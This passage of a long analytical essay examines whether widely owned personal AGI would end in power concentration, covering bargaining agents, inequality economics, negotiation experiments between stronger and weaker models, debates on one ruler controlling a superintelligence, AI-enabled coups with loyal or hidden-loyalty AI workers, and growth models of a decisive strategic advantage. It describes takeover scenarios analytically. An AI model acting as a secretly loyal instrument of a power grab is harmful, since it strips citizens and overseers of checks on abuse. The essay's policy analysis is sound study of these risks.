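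This reply suits personal AGI well, since a pensioner could give that order as easily as a general. But people would have to want influence enough to give the order, and then avoid wasting the influence they gained. Christiano was particularly worried that people would hand over their resources to an AI with different goals because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". The equivalent here would be decent owners investing their savings with a ruthless owner who offered better returns.

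Christiano doesn't claim that the assumption is true. Wei Dai suggested that it was really a goal, something people should try to make true. Christiano replied that he had meant it as an assumption for the sake of argument, and agreed that the goal deserved a better name. He also lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, some of them because people care about things other than influence, such as staying alive. A ruthless owner is less of a problem here than a hostile AI, because the owner also needs air and food.

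### A balance among a hundred AGIs

Containment might be easier to organise among fewer parties. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has warned about centralised power. When Herd discussed Buterin's views, a reader asked him about a world with roughly a hundred obedient AGIs. Most governments would have one, as might some companies and rich individuals. Everyone else would rent a customised AGI, with limits on the values they could give it.

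In this proposal, any of the hundred AGIs could in theory destroy everything, but the other 99 would oppose it. They would also prevent anyone from creating a new AGI that was likely to try. The AGIs would know enough about one another to predict who would win a war, so the weaker side would give way without fighting. Ideally, no single AGI would have more than 20% of the total power.

Herd wished this would work but expected it to last no more than a few years. He thought all the holders would want to make their AGIs smarter as fast as possible and would at least plan new weapons, even if they had agreed not to build any. He believed nuclear deterrence worked because the weapons were so destructive and belonged only to states, which had many vulnerable targets to lose. Deterrence also requires knowing who attacked. An AGI that could disguise its attacks might provoke two rivals into fighting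 each other.

As in his prisoner's dilemma, even sane, well-meaning AGI holders might be tempted to strike first if their visions of the future were incompatible. Excluding every bad actor would therefore not make the group safe.

Another participant thought the hundred holders would quickly merge instead. War wastes resources, so some deal would always leave both sides better off, and better information technology would make it easier to check that everyone was keeping to it. Suppose two holders have an even chance of winning a war that destroys a tenth of everything. Each can expect 45% of the original total from fighting, but would get 50% from an equal split.

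The possibility of a surprise attack can prevent a merger. If whoever strikes first wins 90% of the time, striking first is worth 81% to either holder, and they can't both get 81% from a deal. They would first have to make surprise attacks impossible, for instance by opening their factories and computers to each other. They therefore can't merge without checking each other's systems, and the checks have to work before one of them loses patience.

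Herd also wondered how anyone would know that a party to the merger wouldn't later go back on it. He added that a winner who cared mainly about the very long run would hardly mind the damage from a war, because the losses would be tiny compared with everything that came afterwards. The other participant thought people were very unlikely to care so little about near-term deaths, but conceded that one party might dominate the merger if it had the best weapons.

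The hundred-AGI proposal would also give ordinary people much less than a personal AGI, because they would be customers of the hundred holders. That arrangement might stop a ruthless individual, but it would leave ordinary people little bargaining power in a merger.

### Agents that bargain for their owners

Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the fullest positive account of a world in which everyone has a personal agent. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. In practice, finding everyone affected, negotiating with them and enforcing the result usually costs too much, so governments impose general rules instead. Krier thinks AGI agents could make these costs very small.

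One of his examples is a family whose child has asthma. Their agent sets a price for diesel lorries to use the street, and a delivery company's agent works out whether to pay it or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents drop the price at once. In another, a factory wants to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents immediately form a coalition and demand compensation. Today such residents often lose to a single company because organising them would be too expensive.

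The containment argument is weak because it needs decent owners to act together, but bargaining through their agents could help. Suppose a system for detecting hidden factories would cost a million owners $1,000 each. Everybody would benefit from it, but few would want to pay without knowing that others would too. Their agents could sign a contract that takes effect only if 900,000 owners join, so nobody would pay for a system that never got built. Some owners would still hope to benefit without paying, and ruthless owners could use their own agents to find accomplices just as easily.

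Krier doesn't expect bargaining to work on the worst people. He concedes that someone who intends to release a pathogen "is not a market participant to be bargained with", and that his system of agents could do little to stop them. He leaves that to the state, which must also enforce contracts and forbid actions that could cause a catastrophe. He thinks agents could make the state better at this by helping it coordinate and respond faster.

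The agents Krier describes also do not obey their owners in everything. He compares the limits on them to Russian dolls. The outermost is the law, so an agent may not help its owner commit fraud, hire a killer or obtain materials for a biological weapon. The next is the rules of the company that provides the agent, and owners may adapt it to their own values only within both limits. Krier expects competition between companies to make agents loyal to their users. But if users could switch to a provider that ignored the law, or run an altered model themselves, the legal limit would depend on the state's ability to catch them.

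Wealth would still matter if everyone had a personal AGI. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell the right to pollute his land cheaply because he needs the cash, and suggests giving everyone vouchers or a basic allowance of computing power. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* notes that Coase's theorem doesn't address whether the distribution is fair. It also argues that stable coalitions need technology that gives their members good reason to trust that agreements will be kept. The essay likes much of Krier's vision but objects to his focus on personal agents, which it considers only a small part of what AI could do for cooperation. It sees no need to wait for AGI before starting to use AI for this purpose.

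Trust is hardest to establish when one party is much stronger than the others. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because no higher authority can enforce the promise. Krier hopes that public records of agents' agreements and automated auditing would make abuse riskier. But the state he envisions has to be strong enough to stop any ruthless owner, and decent owners would then depend on whoever controlled it.

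## The case that control ends with a few people in any event

People who hold the third view expect power to end up in a few hands even if no ruthless owner seizes it. Owners who start with more could pull further ahead of the rest by lawful means. Or stopping a single dangerous owner could take so much power that the protectors end up in charge, as with Krier's strong state.

### Outgrowing everyone else within the law

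Equal growth would leave everyone's share unchanged, but investors rarely all do equally well. Suppose the richest 1% of a million owners start with 30% of all resources. They spend little and their holdings grow by 10% a year, while the other 990,000 owners spend more and grow theirs by 7%. After 30 years the richest 1% hold about half of everything, and after 60 years about 69%. This happens without any cheating, and even though the other owners are 58 times richer than when they started.

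Economists disagree about whether this happens in real economies. Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and can get higher returns, unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a large war intervenes. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was probably wrong about the past, because capital and labour complement each other. When there are more hammers than workers to use them, hammers lose value and workers' labour gains it. The more the rich invested, the more they needed workers.

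Machines that can do all the work would remove this check on inequality, because they could use the hammers too. Trammell and Patel therefore think Piketty is probably right about the future. In Patel's summary of the essay, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors end up controlling "all the galaxies". In a Forethought interview, *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, Trammell adds that inheritance would matter far more after full automation and that poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones.

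Owning a personal AGI would be only partial protection. If the software is cheap to copy, competition will push the price of an AGI's work down towards the cost of the processors and electricity it uses. Most of the profit would then go to people who own processors and power plants. A pensioner's AGI might earn very little, even if it were as capable as a billionaire's.

How far this would go depends on things nobody has measured for an automated economy. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), an economist's reply to Trammell and Patel, mentions four of them: how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, how much investment returns differ and who actually pays taxes. Even extreme inequality would not amount to control by a few people, because the richest 1% in the example are 10,000 people with no particular reason to act together.

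Control by a handful of people is more likely if large organisations have an advantage over small ones. They often do, but their growth usually reaches a limit. Wei Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) argues that AGI would weaken that limit. As Rohin Shah summarised the argument in the comments, the costs of coordinating human employees grow faster than the workforce. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, while a thousand people form 499,500. Employees also have their own careers and opinions. AGIs that all served the same owner would have much less to disagree about, so one owner could run a far larger organisation.

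Dai also applied this to countries. A government could hand its economy to AGIs that served a supreme leader or a small, highly coordinated group. It could then outcompete any country that refused to do the same and had no other advantage. The countries that most valued their citizens' independence might fall behind for that reason.

AGI would also make it easier for separate owners to work together, as Krier hopes. If a thousand small owners could agree on everything as easily as the departments of one company, the company would gain little from its size. Dai's argument therefore holds only if AGI eases coordination more within organisations than between them. That seems plausible, because two AGIs with the same owner don't need a contract to trust each other, but nobody knows how large the difference would be.

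Some inequality would come from the AIs themselves. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) studies differences in who can get AI agents, how good the agents are and how many each person can run. It argues that running many agents is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool. A dominant firm could use its data to improve its agents, attract more customers with them, and so collect more data. Early advantages could also compound in social life if some people's agents managed their professional networks and their children's education.

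The number of agents matters most when everyone has the same AGI, since a rich owner can then run more copies but not better ones. The research that Sharp and colleagues review is mixed. Adding agents can improve results, especially on hard tasks, but very similar agents increasingly repeat one another's work, and the benefit of adding more may fall sharply. A billionaire with a million copies of one AGI might not make discoveries a million times as fast. But the copies could still run a million different shops, because thinking alike wouldn't matter for that work.

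Sharp and colleagues don't treat growing inequality as inevitable. If AI keeps getting cheaper, a new company could do work that used to require a large staff. Agents could also fill in forms and claim benefits for people who can't afford an accountant or a lawyer.

### What people lose when a weaker agent represents them

Two experiments have measured what happens when unequal agents bargain. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents trade their belongings for a week. Each employee received a $100 budget and told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employees. In the market whose trades the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

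Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth roughly 12 or 13% of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

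The employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference either. The employees' similar ratings weaken the argument that decent owners would respond to a threat, because people who don't know they are losing have no reason to get a better agent or complain.

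These were volunteers from one company, trading mostly cheap things with colleagues, and Anthropic points out that it did not make the market especially competitive. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated larger purchases. Its dataset covered 100 real products, including cars, electronics and homes, and the main experiment used 50 of them. Both agents knew the retail price. The seller's agent also knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent knew its own budget, which ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Nine models played both roles against one another for up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

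Zhu and colleagues compared three weak models with a strong one, DeepSeek-R1. The weak models paid 1 to 2% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 than it would have paid in their place, and received 7 to 14% less when selling to it than it would have received. The average sale in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so expensive homes must have strongly affected the results. In another test, with six versions of the same model, the larger versions generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

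Weak agents also made mistakes unrelated to their opponents. The worst of the nine exceeded its buyer's budget about 12% of the time. Wealth was a disadvantage in one respect, because agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford and got discounts up to nine percentage points smaller than agents with tight budgets did. A wealthy owner could easily avoid this by giving the agent a lower limit.

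A loss of 2% on one purchase is trivial, but an owner whose entire holdings went through ten such trades a year would lose 18% of them. The owners on the other side of those trades would gain that money and could spend it on even better agents. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show whether this happens. Both also compared different models, and neither gave anyone a thousand copies of the model that everyone else was using, so they support the tiered version of the scenario much better than the version in which everyone has the same AGI.

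*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposed remedies for inequality between agents. One is a basic level of service for everyone, and the other is credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The paper argues that the problem probably won't be easy to solve. Credentials might protect two neighbours selling each other furniture, but a customer who could deal only with weak agents couldn't buy from a large retailer with a strong one. The paper also predicts that agents will reduce one existing inequality, the power that online platforms have over their users.

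### Preventing a disaster by putting someone in charge

An attempt to keep people safe could also concentrate control. Herd sets out this argument in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one*, his August 2026 debate with a writer who goes by cousin_it. They exchanged drafts privately for about ten rounds over a month, each strengthening his statement in response to the other's, and still disagreed when they published.

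Like Tyre, Herd doubts that defenders can prepare for every new weapon. Somebody would therefore have to stop people from building the worst ones, which would require knowing what everyone was doing with their AGI. This surveillance would have to become more and more detailed as computers and factories shrink and spread. Whoever ran it would have the concentrated power that wide ownership was supposed to prevent.

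A small group could instead have much stronger AIs than everyone else and use them to police the rest. Herd objects that an AI strong enough to defeat every attack could probably also crush any opposition. Ordinary people would still have their own AGIs, but these would give them little protection from the group. He doubts that anyone could give ordinary people AIs strong enough to keep the group in check but too weak to build a superweapon.

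Herd therefore concludes that wide ownership of such systems ends either in disaster or in somebody gaining enough power to prevent one. If the first groups with AGI stop its spread, as he predicts, power is concentrated from the start. In the comments, he guesses that the decision will probably fall to whoever is president of the United States at the time.

His argument covers only AI that could threaten humanity's existence. He wants wide access until AI reaches that point, and thinks the next generation of open-weight models might even improve the odds of a good outcome.

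cousin_it replies that the rest of the world's technology improves too. If somebody makes a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can find the cure in another basement. A police drone can shoot down an assassin's drone, and the AI of the National Security Agency, the American electronic spy agency, can stop a cyberattack. One reader called this a bet that every existential threat individuals will ever be able to create favours the defender. cousin_it answered that it has not become easier for small groups to kill on a vast scale. Only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons, and powerful countries have always been able to kill huge numbers of people, as the Mongols did. He accepted that somebody might one day invent a machine that could destroy the world from a basement, but he considered the danger from AI-assisted rulers much more certain.

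His own examples show how hard it is to manage without powerful protectors. The police and the spy agency belong to what he calls "the big guy with the big AI", and Herd would ask what stops them from using that AI against everyone else.

Stopping attacks is a different job from ruling a country, and a police force that can shoot down any drone does not automatically control the courts, the budget or the next election. Several bodies that answer to different people could also share the job of stopping attacks. Herd himself suggests that encryption and publicly verifiable AIs might let many parties run the surveillance together and see only what security requires. Another reader wanted to keep today's arrangement, in which AI companies restrict what their customers can do, but to choose the restrictions more democratically. This reader proposed, as a "crazy undeveloped moonshot idea", putting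 the servers on the Moon, where nobody could secretly tamper with them.

Nobody has built anything like this on the scale Herd thinks necessary. His dilemma shows that prevention could concentrate power and that its designers need to limit the protectors as well as the attackers, but it doesn't show that the designers must fail.

### Whether a secure ruler would be kind

If a few people end up in control, the outcome depends heavily on how they behave. Herd thinks that one person with complete and secure control of a superintelligence would probably treat everyone else well. He puts the chance of good or very good outcomes at 90 to 99%, and the chance of a truly horrible one at 1 to 10% for the people most likely to gain control. These numbers are his own judgement, and he says he looked for better evidence or arguments in either direction and found none.

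Herd's main reason is that past rulers were cruel largely because they were afraid or wanted something. Most kings who lost power risked torture and death for themselves and their families, so they had strong reasons to crush rivals. He attributes the atrocities in the Congo under Leopold II of Belgium to the rubber trade. His other example is Russian serfdom, though he says he learned about it entirely by asking AI models. Some of the worst abuses seem to have occurred when a nobleman faced ruin and tried to squeeze more out of his serfs.

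A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and no need for anyone's labour, and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. Such a ruler could also get honest advice. Herd contrasts this with a Soviet party official who promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, and then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years. Herd also writes that "secure power probably purifies", and expects most people to become better over decades or centuries of safety.

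cousin_it uses Leopold to argue the opposite. The king was good to the Belgians while he was horrible to the Congolese, and cousin_it concludes that people's treatment depends mostly on how much less power they have than their ruler. To the objection that an AI-assisted ruler wouldn't need forced labour, he replies that the early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans either. Herd thinks that case was about land, which a ruler with a whole galaxy would not have to take from anyone. But someone that rich might also decide to create new creatures that he liked better than people. Even a well-meaning ruler could force his religion or ideology on everybody.

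They also disagree about the AI's advice. cousin_it says that rulers have always wanted yes-men and would choose an AI that agreed with them, which might gradually convince them that other people mattered less. Herd thinks a superintelligence would flatter its owner only if told to, and that the owner would remember giving the order. One reader compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and grows up only if he asks for that too. The reader suspected that most people would not think to ask. Herd says he is not certain they would, and that he wanted to convey this uncertainty.

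A ruler with rivals would have far fewer of the advantages that Herd describes. cousin_it argues that if several powerful people compete, those who spend the least on ordinary people will have the most left for the competition, and will probably win. Herd agrees that rivalry makes powerful people worse, but he expects the worst of it to be short and thinks that even 1% of a rapidly growing economy would give everyone more than they have ever had. cousin_it answers that competition can use up any amount of resources. He also points to homelessness that would be easy to prevent today as evidence that people aren't necessarily generous when they can afford to be.

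This is a serious limitation, because "a few people" could easily mean three governments that distrust one another. They would have enormous power over everyone else but would lack the security that is supposed to make a ruler kind. Herd's optimism would apply only after one of them had defeated or absorbed the others, and he admits the transition could be rough.

Herd's preference for a few holders also rests partly on the risk of badly misaligned AI, which the personal AGI scenario leaves out. When more people race to build stronger systems, there are more chances for one of them to create an AI that obeys nobody. Herd says that if there were no serious risk of misalignment, he would be undecided between concentration and proliferation. He also gives no estimate for wide ownership to compare with his 1 to 10%, so readers can't tell how much safer he thinks concentration is.

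The two writers disagree less than their debate suggests. In the comments, Herd says he was arguing against giving everyone an AI capable of taking over the world, while cousin_it was arguing against giving one to the elite. Herd thinks both arguments are right. Both writers would prefer an AI with good values of its own, or no such AI at all.

### Keeping the powerful accountable

cousin_it's example of the benefits of spreading power is India, where he says regular famines killed many millions under British rule and stopped with independence. But independence did not give each Indian a weapon. It replaced a distant government with one that had to face Indian voters, so the example supports accountable government better than it supports personal AGI.

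Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, also worries that concentration of power, whether in a few organisations or in the AI itself, could be the "default path". In *All Watched Over* (2026), he notes that small, cheap computers took over from the mainframes of large companies, but that AI is going the other way because more intelligence takes more computing power, data and electricity. He thinks people can still choose another path, and that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence.

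Barak accepts that the dangers are real. But the Soviet spies of the McCarthy era were real too, and he thinks Americans gave up too much freedom to fight them. He also doubts that the world could centralise power for the emergency and share it out afterwards, since bloody revolutions often lead to authoritarian regimes. This matters for Herd's hope that a secure ruler would improve over time, because nobody would be able to remove a ruler who didn't.

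Barak's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes a danger in obedience itself. A government that wants to persecute its opponents today needs willing officials, some of whom may leak documents or resign, but AI agents might do neither. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* also lists AI workers loyal only to their leaders as a risk, along with hidden loyalties and exclusive access to the best systems. It identifies the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as most likely to stage such a coup. A president's obedient AGIs could replace thousands of people who might have refused orders, a risk that is easy to miss because the personal AGI scenario usually treats obedience as a benefit for the owner.

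Barak would fill that gap by giving strong AI to courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens, so that they can watch the government. An AI monitor can read far more documents than a human inspector, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, which makes it easier to show it secrets. He doesn't want AI to fill the gap by refusing orders on moral grounds, because an AI in a classified facility might not know enough to recognise a power grab, and he thinks it undemocratic for companies to decide when their models should rebel.

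He also expects defence to have the advantage against ruthless individuals in many kinds of conflict, if good actors have far more computing power than bad ones and use it wisely. He is fairly confident about this in cybersecurity but less so for biological weapons, so he supports narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks.

Barak thinks a permanent underclass could not last in a democracy, because voters would demand a remedy. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, are less sure that democracy would survive. They compare AI to oil. A government funded by oil revenue doesn't depend on taxing its people's work, and often neglects them. If AI did nearly all the work, governments and companies everywhere would have less reason to invest in ordinary people's education, health or goodwill.

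Herd starts from the same premise as Drago and Laine, that the powerful would no longer need anyone else. Herd concludes that the powerful would have no reason to exploit people, while Drago and Laine conclude that the powerful would have no reason to look after them. Both can be true, in which case people's lives would depend on what the powerful happened to want, unless somebody else could constrain them.

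Drago and Laine want to protect the world against AI catastrophes, spread AI to ordinary people and strengthen democratic institutions. In the long run, they want AI that serves individual users, which is close to a personal AGI. They think protection matters partly because security threats lead people to call for centralised control. A city that could detect a new virus early and make a vaccine quickly would have less need to watch what everyone's AGI was doing, so protection of this kind would also weaken Herd's dilemma.

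### Sharing resources as well as AGIs

People with the same AGI would still have very different amounts to spend. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents could use to bid for shared resources. This builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that an auction would be a fair way to divide resources if everyone had equal purchasing power. A billionaire's agent would start with as much of the currency as a pensioner's, and if both wanted the same hour on a powerful computer, the one whose owner cared more about it could bid more.

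The proposal is meant for a deliberately designed market and would cover only the resources put into it. The billionaire could still use ordinary money to buy processors elsewhere. Equal budgets also don't make up for unequal agents. Everyone in Project Deal started with $100, and the people with the weaker model still got worse prices. If users could save or sell the currency, their holdings would soon differ, so somebody would have to keep handing out more.

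Sharp and colleagues discuss a related idea, universal basic agency, which would entitle every citizen to a useful agent, even if other people had better ones or more of them. They warn that if a government used a single provider, it could weaken competition and leave people stuck with that provider. Universal basic agency also would not reduce existing fortunes. Trammell and Patel propose a progressive tax on capital, which they consider essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The tax would have to apply worldwide, because owners could otherwise move their processors and factories to a country that didn't tax them.

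## When a head start grows into dominance

In the earlier example of lawful inequality, the richest 1% needed decades to gain a dominant share, and a ruthless owner who starts with a millionth would have to increase their share much more. Herd claims that this owner would begin all-out growth first. Whether that head start leads to dominance depends mostly on how fast holdings can double, how long the others wait, and whether they then grow as fast.

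### A head start at equal rates

Suppose a bad actor's holdings are one millionth of everyone else's combined holdings, and they double every 30 days once he tells his AGI to grow them as fast as it can. The others start 90 days later and then double theirs every 30 days too. His holdings double three times before theirs start to grow, so he goes from one millionth of their total to eight millionths. After that both sides grow at the same rate, so ten years later he still has eight millionths of what they have.

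The same calculation works for any rate. Holdings that start at *x*₀ and grow continuously at a rate *g* reach *x*₀e^(*gt*) after a time *t*, where e is about 2.718. They double every ln 2 / *g*, where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693, so a doubling time of 30 days means growth of about 2.3% a day. A head start of length *T* multiplies the owner's relative size by

e^(*gT*),

and it does so only once. With *T* = 90 days, the factor is 8.

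Even then, the others together have 125,000 times as much as he does. To match them, he would need to grow a millionfold in total, which takes about 20 doublings, or 598 days in which nobody else grows at all.

### When one side keeps growing faster

The result is very different if the bad actor's growth rate stays higher. Let the others start with *R* times his holdings and grow at a lower rate *h*. He draws level when e^(*gt*) equals *R*e^(*ht*), which happens at

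*t* = ln *R* / (*g* − *h*).

If they double every 60 days and he doubles every 30, he gains one doubling on them every 60 days. He needs about 20, so he catches up after 1,196 days.

| What everyone else does | His holdings after a year, compared with theirs | When he draws level |
|---|---|---|
| Double every 30 days, starting 90 days after him | 0.0008% | Never |
| Double every 60 days, starting when he does | 0.007% | Day 1,196 |
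| Double every 60 days, starting 90 days after him | 0.02% | Day 1,106 |
| Do not grow | 0.46% | Day 598 |

The 90-day head start brings his victory forward by only 90 days out of more than three years. Nearly all of his advantage comes from doubling faster than the others, and he has to double much faster to win that soon. If the others doubled every 33 days instead of every 60, he would need 18 years.

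His small starting share gives the others only limited protection. If the world's resources were split equally among eight billion people instead of a million, he would start with 8,000 times less, but he would need only 13 more doublings to make up the difference. If the others did not grow, he would match their combined resources on day 987 instead of day 598. Decent owners who rely on having most of the resources therefore also have to grow about as fast as he does.

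If nobody responds, after a year he will still have less than half a percent of what they have, so they might not feel much urgency. But he would then need less than eight more months to catch up.

### Growth that speeds up with size

So far each side's growth rate has stayed constant. It might instead rise as an owner gets larger, because a larger owner can run more AGIs, which do more research and find ways to grow faster still. The simplest equation for this is

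d*x*/d*t* = *kx*²,

where *k* is a constant. Holdings then grow at a percentage rate of *kx*, so an owner twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. The solution is

*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ / (1 − *kx*₀*t*).

The denominator reaches zero at time 1/(*kx*₀), and *x* grows without bound as that time approaches. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation can describe growth only until something runs out.

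If an owner's holdings first double in 30 days and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before (15 days, then 7.5, and so on), the holdings become unbounded by day 60. A rival that starts half as large needs those 60 days for its first doubling, which only brings it to the larger owner's starting size. Its own holdings would not become unbounded until day 120.

A lone bad actor has no hope of growing into dominance if everyone else works together. If their combined holdings became unbounded after 60 days, his would take 60 million days, or about 164,000 years, to do the same.

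But a million decent owners might each grow separately, so that none is larger than the bad actor. A head start then gives him a larger advantage than it did at a constant growth rate. If each owner alone would take 60 days to reach the point where the equation gives infinite size, and he starts 30 days before the rest, then by day 59 he has grown 60-fold while each of them has not quite doubled. He is 31 times as large as any one of them, but still has only about 0.003% of their combined total. According to the equation, he would overtake all of them together less than three seconds before the end of day 60.

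No factory could expand like that. If holdings can never double faster than once a week, every owner's holdings eventually double weekly, with the others 30 days behind the leader. From then on, his holdings stay about 20 times as large as each of theirs.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson applies the same equation to countries. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much. If it did, and if countries didn't trade with or copy one another, the largest would end up producing more than 99% of the world's output.

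Trade changes this, because countries that trade grow roughly as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest on its own, and he thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

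A personal AGI owner with a millionth share is nowhere near this threshold. He would also have to buy from the people he wants to outgrow, and selling to him would help them grow. Even large countries can't make everything themselves. Davidson points out that making advanced chips involves essential steps in several countries, and imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level.

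Ruthless owners might try to get past half by joining forces, but Davidson describes how such a bloc could split. Out of 100 equal owners, 51 could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to their 25 partners, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, or a government could stop its own citizens from splitting off.

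### One company against the world

Davidson also considers a single company, which is closer to the personal AGI scenario. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might gain by being the first to automate its own research. It would then have to use its temporary lead in thinking to build factories, machines and robots before anyone caught up.

He generously assumes that the company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. The company's capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. The company would also have to keep the government from intervening during that time.

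Davidson thought this unlikely, because he expected physical capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI. He later added that it was more plausible if the starting point came after a rapid burst of AI improving its own software. The bad actor in the worked example starts with a millionth of $400 trillion, or $400 million, which puts him far behind this company. If his capital doubled once a year, he would need about 20 years to catch up with the rest of the world, even if the rest of the world did not grow at all.

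### When others can copy

Davidson is most troubled by the objection that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover each new technology, but followers can buy it, steal it or reverse-engineer it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century by adopting technologies that already existed. Davidson says that when OpenAI announced its o1 model, it made it easier for rivals to build something similar just by publishing a graph of how the model's results improved with more computing power.

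Suppose the bad actor's 30-day doublings depend on a series of new manufacturing techniques, and the others copy each one 60 days after he starts using it. They then follow the same path two doublings behind, so his size relative to theirs grows to four times what it was at the start and stays there. To gain more, he has to keep his methods secret for longer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, once argued that a single AI project could turn a head start into dominance. A project can use its own secrets as well as everything the world publishes, so it can be the most advanced even if all the others together discover more. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three years could be enough.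 He thought there was a more than 30% chance that some project would gain this much power. England tried and failed to keep its industrial methods secret, but he expected an AI project to leak less than a whole economy.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo says he found an important flaw in the argument a few months later. ("DSA" is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world.) Paul Christiano had objected that even the project with the most secrets needs processors, energy and other people's inventions. A project that sells nothing has trouble paying for these, and in a booming economy its budget shrinks compared with everyone else's. Kokotajlo still thought a takeover was possible, but he now saw a strong tendency against it when many parties share in the growth.

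A hidden owner has this problem too. If he sells his best products, other people can study them, and if he doesn't, he has to grow using only what he already has.

But personal AGI could make secrets easier to keep. One person responded to Davidson that an operation run entirely by AIs has no employees who might talk to a rival, so leaks would be much rarer. They also thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it started years, or perhaps months, earlier and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Those conditions would be hard for a country to meet, and an individual would have to meet them too.

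### Running out of chips, energy and materials

A small owner with $400 million of equipment can get through the first few doublings by ordering more processors. After 13 doublings, he would have more than $3 trillion of equipment and would have to compete with the rest of the world for chips or make his own.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles every seven months. An owner who wants to double his own stock every month can do so only by taking a growing share of what the factories produce. His growth would therefore slow just as he was becoming important, unless he had built his own chip industry by then.

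Limits on growth can also erase a lead. Suppose every owner's holdings stop growing at a thousand times their original size, because nobody can get more energy out of what they own. The bad actor's holdings reach that limit on about day 299. The others, who began 90 days later, reach it on about day 389, and his holdings are then again one millionth of theirs.

But it might be possible to claim unused resources before others reach them. Davidson's example is space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that was temporarily far ahead could take most of the solar system's energy and materials, and would keep its lead after everyone else had caught up in technology. He doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources. A race for them would help a ruthless owner only if he could already reach them well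 before anyone else.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The feedback that would make growth accelerate is becoming measurable in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues study it using elasticity, the economics term for the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another.

Suppose a company finds a way to train equally good models with 1% less computing power. It can use the savings to train a better model, which can help find the next improvement. If this makes the company discover improvements exactly 1% faster, with the same staff and processors, progress is exponential. If the figure is above 1%, progress keeps accelerating on its own. Below 1%, it gradually slows unless the company hires more people or buys more chips. The equation d*x*/d*t* = *kx*² corresponds to a figure of 2%.

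To find out which case applies today, Cunningham and colleagues combine three estimates: how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort grows, how much more capable models become when algorithms get more efficient, and how much research effort grows when models become more capable. The third is the hardest to measure, so they calculate how large it would have to be. They find that each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests, would have to increase research productivity by 15%.

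They then make a rough comparison with Anthropic. Its Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a compound increase of roughly 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. Reaching it would have required about a tenfold gain.

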